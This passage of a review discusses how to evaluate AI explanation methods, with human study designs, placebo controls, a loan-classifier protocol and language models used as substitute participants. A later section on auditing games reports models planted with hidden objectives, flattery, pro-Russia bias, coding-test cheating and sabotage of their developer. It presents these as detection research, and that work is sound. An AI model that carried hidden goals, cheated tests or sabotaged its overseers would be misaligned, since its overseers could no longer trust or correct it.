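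Researchers still use the original order without such a group. In Hong and Roth's 2026 study of GPT-4's explanations, every participant first made predictions without explanations. Accuracy then rose by 2 percentage points, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, which practice could easily explain. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and practice may have contributed to that too.

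### Alternating study and test

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples when they made their predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) shortened the gap between learning and prediction by giving participants one test item after every two training items. The 173 participants each worked through 20 training and 10 test items in about 90 minutes.

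The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with 88% to 90% for the models, so participants had few useful beliefs to rely on. They guessed the model's output for each review and then had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in its output. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for instance, but could not change the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. Participants saw highlighting only in training, after they had guessed.

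The table gives the results for a BERT-based classifier. In the last two groups, the highlighting came from a simpler model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate the classifier. The last group also saw a list of the 40 words that most influenced the simpler model.

| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Fall in confidence, training (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
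|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Simpler model's highlighting | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Highlighting and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, but the editing task distinguished between the methods. Integrated gradients helped while they were on the screen but made almost no difference in the test, so a study without a separate test would have overestimated what people learned from them. The word list had a large, lasting effect, lowering the model's confidence by 14 points more than having no explanation did (95% interval 9 to 20). That interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis did not account for the similarity between answers from the same person, but even an interval twice as wide would exclude zero.

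Editing requires less knowledge than prediction. A participant who knows that "My husband" makes a review look fake to the model can remove those words, even if she cannot tell how they combine with the rest of the review. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) similarly found that heatmaps helped people learn about particular features an image classifier was sensitive to, but hardly helped them predict its output for new images. An editing task can detect this partial knowledge, though it also rewards memorising a list of words.

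Arora and colleagues did not run a version with all the training first, so their study cannot show how much alternating helped people remember. It also cannot rule out a small benefit to prediction, because the guessing scores included the training items, and participants made their first guess before seeing any explanation. In a session this long, alternating also helps by spreading out the test items, so they do not all come when participants are most tired.

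### Uninformative and fully informative controls

Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to a single condition to avoid order effects between conditions. They also left out the true labels, which Hase and Bansal had shown with the examples. Each of the three sessions had five examples and seven test images, and the whole study took five to eight minutes. Only the examples came with explanations, and they stayed available during the test so that participants did not have to memorise them.

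Besides the group without explanations, a placebo group saw uninformative heatmaps that marked visually striking parts of the image, in case seeing any heatmap made people pay more attention. Each of the other groups saw explanations from one of six real methods. There were about 30 people per group for each task. The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions for three of those methods.

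| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The uninformative heatmap did not help, so extra attention is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's 21-point lead over no explanation on the husky and wolf task. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. The uninformative heatmap lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points on two tasks and raised it slightly on the third. With 30 people in a group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

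The best method depended on the task. The husky classifier relied on the background, which a heatmap shows clearly. In the task with two species of fox, participants did no better with any explanation method than without explanations. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for, so they help little when the important parts of both classes look alike. A study with a single classifier therefore cannot show that one explanation method is better in general.

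When examples stay on the screen, participants can match a new image to the most similar example without working out a rule. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), 39% of people who saw explanations only during training mentioned this kind of matching, compared with 6% of those who also saw them during the test.

Im and colleagues also used the opposite of a placebo, a synthetic heatmap designed to give the answer away. In one task, people with machine-learning experience judged which of two vehicle detectors was more likely to classify an image correctly. They were right 67.8% of the time without explanations and 75.6% with the synthetic heatmap, but the difference was not statistically significant. The percentages suggest that each group had only about six people. When even this heatmap produces no clear benefit, a null result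 for a real method is weak evidence that the method does not help, because the sample may be too small or participants may not know how to read heatmaps.

### Finding a known bias

Researchers can also build a bias into a model and ask participants to find it. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) presents software for this purpose, which generates pictures of two abstract animals, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs, and researchers can make other attributes, such as a particular colour, more common in one animal than the other. A classifier trained on the pictures may then rely on colour as well as leg position.

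These animals, like the aliens in Narayanan and colleagues' study, are new to participants. Photographs lack this advantage. Schuessler and colleagues mention an earlier study in which some participants judging a classifier of horse pictures began to reason about riding equipment.

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used the software to train a classifier that relied on leg position, colour and block shape. They confirmed this by changing one attribute at a time and recording how the output changed. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. In pilot studies, people had tended to call a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so asking about deployment would not have shown whether they had found the bias.

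The study compared two explanation methods with a simple baseline, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output and certainty. One method generated variations of a picture that moved the output from one animal to the other. The other used sample pictures with highlighted regions to show "concepts", which are patterns in the network's internal activity. Each of the 240 participants saw only one type of display. The table gives the share of correct judgments among the 192 people left after exclusions.

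| Attribute | Sorted examples | Generated variations | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The sorted examples were a demanding baseline. The generated variations scored less than 4 points higher overall, which was not a significant difference. They helped more people find the colour bias, but also led more people to think the background mattered, because they changed it slightly. An overall score alone would not have shown either effect. People who saw concepts did worse than guessing, and 81% of them wrongly called the background relevant.

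After reading participants' written reasons, Sixt and colleagues excluded 26% of the concepts group, 23% of the generated variations group and 11% of the sorted examples group for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. Removing confused participants probably made the concepts look better than they were, so the exclusions do not explain the concepts' poor result. The high exclusion rate for generated variations makes their small lead less certain.

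The answer key is also open to dispute. Changing the block shape reversed the model's output in 3.9% of cases, and bending the animal reversed it in 3.6%. Sixt and colleagues still counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, because only shape shifted the output in a fairly consistent direction. A participant who took "relevant" to mean "sometimes changes the output" could reasonably disagree, so the instructions should define the word.

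Sixt and colleagues argue that if a method fails on such simple pictures of abstract animals, it is unlikely to succeed on natural images with similar difficulties. That is plausible, but a method that succeeds on the abstract animals could still fail elsewhere.

### Choosing between explanations side by side

In all of these tasks, participants must remember what they have learned or look back at earlier examples. A side-by-side forced choice removes this problem because both explanations are on the screen at once. It also avoids the order effects of a crossover. Participants may still prefer the left or right position, but researchers can cancel this preference by randomising the positions.

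A drawback of comparison tasks is that people can choose by appearance. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people saw up to six heatmaps for a photograph of an animal and picked the best one or two, or none. The survey did not name the methods, and all the heatmaps had the same format because the original formats had confused people in a pilot. ProtoPNet scored highest, with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for the other two methods.

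The survey also asked which features were most important for recognising each animal, and the answers correlated with people's choices. People who named stripes for tigers and zebras tended to prefer ProtoPNet, while those who named the trunk for elephants tended to prefer another method. Participants may have preferred heatmaps that marked what they would have marked themselves, whether or not the model used those features. Their preference for ProtoPNet therefore does not necessarily mean that it explains the model better.

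People can also prefer explanations that they perform worse with. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants preferred explanations in words to decision trees but made more consecutive mistakes when using the explanations in words. The study found no sign that participants performed best with the type they liked most, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest tendency.

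A forced choice is more informative when it has a right answer, as when Im and colleagues asked which model would classify an image correctly. Researchers who want to study preference itself can include a placebo in some of the pairs. Participants who choose the placebo about half the time are probably not responding to the information in the explanations.

### A protocol for comparing two methods

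Suppose a bank wants to know which of two highlighting methods, A or B, helps people better understand its loan classifier. A between-participant design is safer because both methods explain the same classifier. The table shows one possible study.

| Choice | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** predict outputs for new applications without highlighting; the classifier is right on half, and participants cannot skip any | Reading the output off the explanation, or scoring well by knowing who repays | The test contains many more of the classifier's mistakes than ordinary use would |
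| **Baseline:** a group that sees the same examples and outputs without highlighting | Mistaking practice for a benefit of the explanation | Highlighting may make people pay more attention, whatever it marks |
| **Placebo:** a group that sees the longest entries on each form highlighted | Mistaking extra attention for information about the model | The placebo may mislead people and so exaggerate the benefit of A and B |
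| **Assignment:** screen people first, then assign each at random to one of the four groups | Carry-over, and exclusions that differ between groups | Chance differences in ability |
| **Session:** six rounds, each with four examples and four test applications, in about 20 minutes | Forgetting and fatigue | A method that takes longer to learn will look worse |
| **Main measure:** the share of the 24 test outputs that a participant predicts correctly | Rewarding explanations for being attractive | It does not show whether people would choose to use the explanation |
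| **Analysis:** A minus B, fixed in advance, with random effects for participants and applications | Picking a favourable comparison, or treating one person's answers as independent | The result may not hold for other classifiers |

Each round's test contains one correct approval, one mistaken approval, one correct refusal and one mistaken refusal, in random order. This keeps the rounds comparable, so researchers can plot accuracy over the session. Participants get no feedback on test answers, and each sees a different selection of applications from a large pool.

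A pilot study should give some participants a plain statement of the classifier's most important rule. If they do no better than participants who get no explanation, the researchers need to fix the instructions or the test before recruiting anyone else.

If participants answer 24 questions and differ moderately in ability, their scores might have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A study with 90 people in each of four groups, or 360 in total, would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point difference between A and B.

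| Group | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 60% |
| Placebo | 59% |
| Method A | 70% |
| Method B | 67% |

The 95% interval for each difference between two groups is about ±4 points. A beats the placebo by 11 points and B by 8, so people learned something about the classifier from both methods. The 3-point gap between A and B could be due to chance, and detecting a true difference of that size would take about 350 people in each of those two groups.

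The researchers could finish by showing A and B side by side to the group that had no highlighting, since its members are not yet used to either method. If two-thirds of them chose B, the bank would have a reason to prefer B, because staff may be more willing to use it. The bank would still have no evidence that B helps people understand the classifier better.

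## Language models as substitute participants

A language model could take the loan participant's place. It predicts the classifier's outputs with method A, and then the researchers restart it with an empty context for the same test with method B, so nothing carries over from A. It also doesn't get tired, and it is cheap. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings for *ConSim* on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, for about $7.

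### The procedure and where it came from

Adapted to the loan study, the steps in *ConSim* would be:

1. Describe the task to the language model.
2. Show it example applications with the classifier's outputs and method A's explanations.
3. Give it new applications without explanations and ask what the classifier will output.
4. Record the share of predictions that match the classifier.
5. Start again with an empty context and repeat the test with method B, then with no explanations.

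Researchers call a language model in this role a simulator. Poché and colleagues counted how often each explanation method beat each of the others under identical settings and ranked the methods by these wins. GPT-4o mini and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 gave almost the same ranking when used as simulators. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that human participants would give the same ranking.

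Earlier simulators needed training for each task. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a small language model that learned to predict another model's outputs from the inputs and explanations. Sun still uses such a student model, following a 2022 method by Pruthi and colleagues, and counts an explanation as useful if it helps the student imitate the original model. A trained student can learn signals that people would never notice, such as the code of full stops and commas described earlier.

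By 2023, researchers could give the task to a general language model without training it. *ALMANACS* (2023) used GPT-4 and described the ideal predictor as one that could use only explanations people can read. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judged its simulators by how well they agreed with human simulators.

### Agreement on items and agreement on methods

A language model's answers can match those of human participants on individual explanations, or they can lead to the same conclusion about which explanation method is better. A researcher choosing between methods mainly needs the second kind of agreement.

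Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, measured both. They used a film recommender that finds a path from a film the user has watched to a new one, for example through a shared genre. A language model used different sets of information to write explanations of the recommendations. 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation." Each person saw explanations from only one of the five conditions in the table.

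| Information given to the writing model | People's average (rank) | Models' average (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.63 (1) | 3.55 (2) |
| Lay reader, aim of transparency, viewing history | 3.57 (2) | 3.54 (3) |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 (3) | 3.47 (4) |
| Viewing history | 3.49 (4) | 3.58 (1) |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 (5) | 2.61 (5) |

For individual explanations, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The model closest to people, a version of Grok 4.1, reached 0.446, well below 0.67, the study's minimum for even tentative conclusions. Its rank correlation with people (Kendall's τ) was 0.409. People hardly agreed with each other either, with an α between 0.04 and 0.11 depending on the condition, so no substitute could have matched them all.

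People and models put seven of the ten possible pairs of the five conditions in the same order. Four of those seven pairs include the path condition, which both groups rated lowest by a wide margin. Among the other four conditions, only three of six pairs matched, as expected by chance. The averages for those four were too close for either ranking to be reliable, so the models' ratings were useful only for identifying the lowest-rated condition.

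Even the agreement between people and language models about the least-liked explanations is a reason for caution, because those were the only explanations based on the recommender's actual path. In the condition people liked best, the model writing the explanations had neither the path nor the viewing history, so it invented the user's tastes. Substitutes that reproduce human ratings will also reproduce people's approval of convincing explanations that carry no information about the system.

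### Other comparisons with people

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study with seven language models in place of the participants. The study compared explanations that give the cause of an output with explanations that say what would have changed it. Two of the models matched six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. The models did best on conclusions about predicting outputs and worst on those about confidence. Choosing the best of seven models after seeing the human results probably makes the agreement look better than it would be in a new study.

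*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 language models, including some from 2026, on adaptations of five human studies. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three explanation displays to improve a classifier's training data. For 12 of the 14 models, the ranking of the displays correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had a confidence interval entirely above zero. A random ranking of three displays without ties would correlate positively half the time. Twelve positive correlations out of 14 would still be unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but models from the same company or with similar training data probably make similar errors.

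An effect can have the same direction in language models and people but differ greatly in size. In Hong and Roth's counterfactual simulation, explanations raised a stronger language model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 30, compared with 2 for people. Scoring may account for some of this difference. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which suggests it often declined to guess, whereas people had to answer. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of news headlines, where some models reproduced the direction of human effects and others exaggerated or distorted their size.

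### When the ranking survives

A substitute can get every score wrong and still rank two methods correctly. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be people's average scores with the two methods, and let $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ be the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is safe if

$$|\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B| < |\mu_A - \mu_B|$$

Suppose people correctly predict 70% of the loan classifier's outputs with method A and 67% with method B. A language model that does 12 points better than people with both methods scores 82% and 79%, so A still leads. If it does 12 points better with A but 17 points better with B, it scores 82% and 84%, and the order reverses. This could happen if method B shows a long list of numerical weights, which a language model can process more easily than a person can.

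Language models are therefore most reliable as substitutes when one method is much better than the other, which is also when a small human study would be enough. Running the model 10,000 times does not help with close comparisons, because it only gives a precise estimate of the model's own 2-point lead for B, just as recruiting more people only gives a precise estimate of a biased difference. Repeated runs also cannot show how much people differ from each other.

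### What an empty context leaves in place

Starting with an empty context removes what the model read in the previous condition, but not what it learned in training. In their 2026 follow-up to *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues gave simulators only a task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, yet on several datasets the simulators correctly predicted over 70% of its outputs, so they must have matched at least 40% of its errors. The simulators and the classifier may have found the same texts confusing, or some of the dataset labels may have been wrong.

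Adding explanations changed these predictions only a little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Professor" and "Faculty". Simulators scored the same on average with both. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. The same instruction did not prevent belief bias in people either.

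The simulators in that study were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Stronger models do seem to respond to explanations, though not always usefully. *Would this change your answer?* compared five simulators, the strongest being Claude Opus 4.8 from 2026. Explanations from models with extra training in explaining their behaviour helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A researcher who used only one simulator could have concluded either that these explanations help or that they hurt.

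The order of material within a single prompt can still affect the answer. Wardatzky and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges tend to favour options that come later in a list and text from models of their own family. Researchers can show each pair of explanations in both orders and use judges from several families. Hong and Roth describe another problem, in which the simulator repeats the model's first answer when asked about the altered question. This anchoring occurs within one item, so starting afresh for each condition cannot remove it.

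Long, dense explanations also tend to get higher ratings. In the film study, the correlation between length and rating was 0.51 for language models and 0.46 for people. Harder text also got higher ratings, especially from the models (the correlation between reading ease and rating was −0.53 for models and −0.31 for people). Asking for predictions instead of ratings reduces this problem. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, rewriting the most important evidence as fluent text improved a language model's predictions only very slightly.

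Restarting the language model for each condition does not guarantee that it simulates the same participant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that simulated users with identical descriptions can differ between conditions. Suppose researchers tell a model to answer as a 30-year-old man, and method A uses technical language. The model may answer more like an engineer with A than with B, because engineers are more likely to discuss such material in its training data. The comparison then mixes the effect of the method with the effect of expertise. Stating more of the participant's traits in the prompt, including expertise, reduces this problem.

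Removing all memory may also make a substitute less like a person. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared models that could see their earlier answers with models that judged each item separately. The models with memory varied more but tended to match the human conclusions better. People also learn during a session, and a study of how well an explanation teaches needs participants who can learn. A sensible compromise is to keep memory within each condition and clear it between conditions.

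### Searching for a planted flaw more than once

Restarting is especially useful in auditing games, in which investigators search a model for a flaw that researchers planted in it. A human investigator can play each game only once, the extreme case of carry-over, because she cannot search afresh for a flaw she already knows. Researchers therefore need different people for each tool when they compare two tools on the same model, and skilled investigators are scarce.

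In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams discovered it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from later that year, describes giving the same problem to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly reveal a model's internal activity. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

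In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made much larger comparisons. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, in 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or about 11,600 investigations. People could not realistically have done that many. Each behaviour also appeared in four models, so a person who found it in one would have recognised it in the other three.

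The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generated varied text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most interpretability tools helped on some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that only prompted the model. In one favourable case, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Taken alone, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers picked the case as an illustration, and the tool provided little benefit across the full set of models.

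These results show which tools help this agent, but human investigators might use the same tools differently. The agent never used a basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it had one. When sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An experienced programmer might have recognised the clue. Anthropic likewise found that its agents sometimes struggled in ways people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. These struggles make it harder to infer which tools would help people.

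Restarting the agent also does not erase what its developers learned from earlier runs. Anthropic's researchers used the hidden-objective game both to improve their agent and to test it, so what they learned could have influenced the agent's instructions. A later language model's training data could even include the solution. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied the background material in automated auditors' starting instructions, such as the summary of a related benchmark, and found that their results can depend on it. Running the same agent again repeats any bias in its instructions.

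People can still do the final check. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. Someone guessing at random on each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

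### Piloting, screening and calibration

Substitutes are well suited to pilot studies, where the aim is to find faults in the experiment before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' written reasoning to check whether a question is likely to mean the same thing to different groups. In the loan study, a language model could attempt the test without explanations. If it scores highly, the researchers should look for clues in the applications, or add more cases on which the classifier is wrong. They could also include a worthless explanation that only names the output, to check whether an explanation can raise scores just by giving the answer away.

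Substitutes can also screen a long list of explanation methods, provided researchers eliminate only those that score clearly worst. In the film study, dropping the condition the models rated lowest would have removed the one people liked least, but keeping only the condition the models rated highest would have kept people's fourth choice out of five. It is safer to use several strong language models, compare each method with a no-explanation condition, and test any methods with similar scores in a human study.

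The human study still has to settle close comparisons and measure anything that depends on the people themselves, such as tiredness, trust or whether they bother to read the explanation. A language model can reduce the number of participants if the researchers use human answers to correct its errors. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration and distinguish it from adjusting prompts until the simulated answers look human. A simple version is

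$$\text{corrected lead} = L_{\text{all}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - L_{\text{sample}})$$

where $L$ is method A's lead over B among simulated participants and $H$ is its lead among people. Suppose A leads by 9 points when a language model judges 2,000 loan applications. On a random sample of 100 of these, A leads by 8 points with the model and 3 with people. The corrected lead is $9 + (3 - 8) = 4$ points.

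How much simulated answers reduce the number of people a study needs depends on how well they agree with human answers on individual items. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best weighting of the correction, a correlation of $r$ between simulated and human answers reduces the number of people needed by a fraction $r^2$. At a correlation of 0.4, a study that would have needed 360 people would still need about 300.
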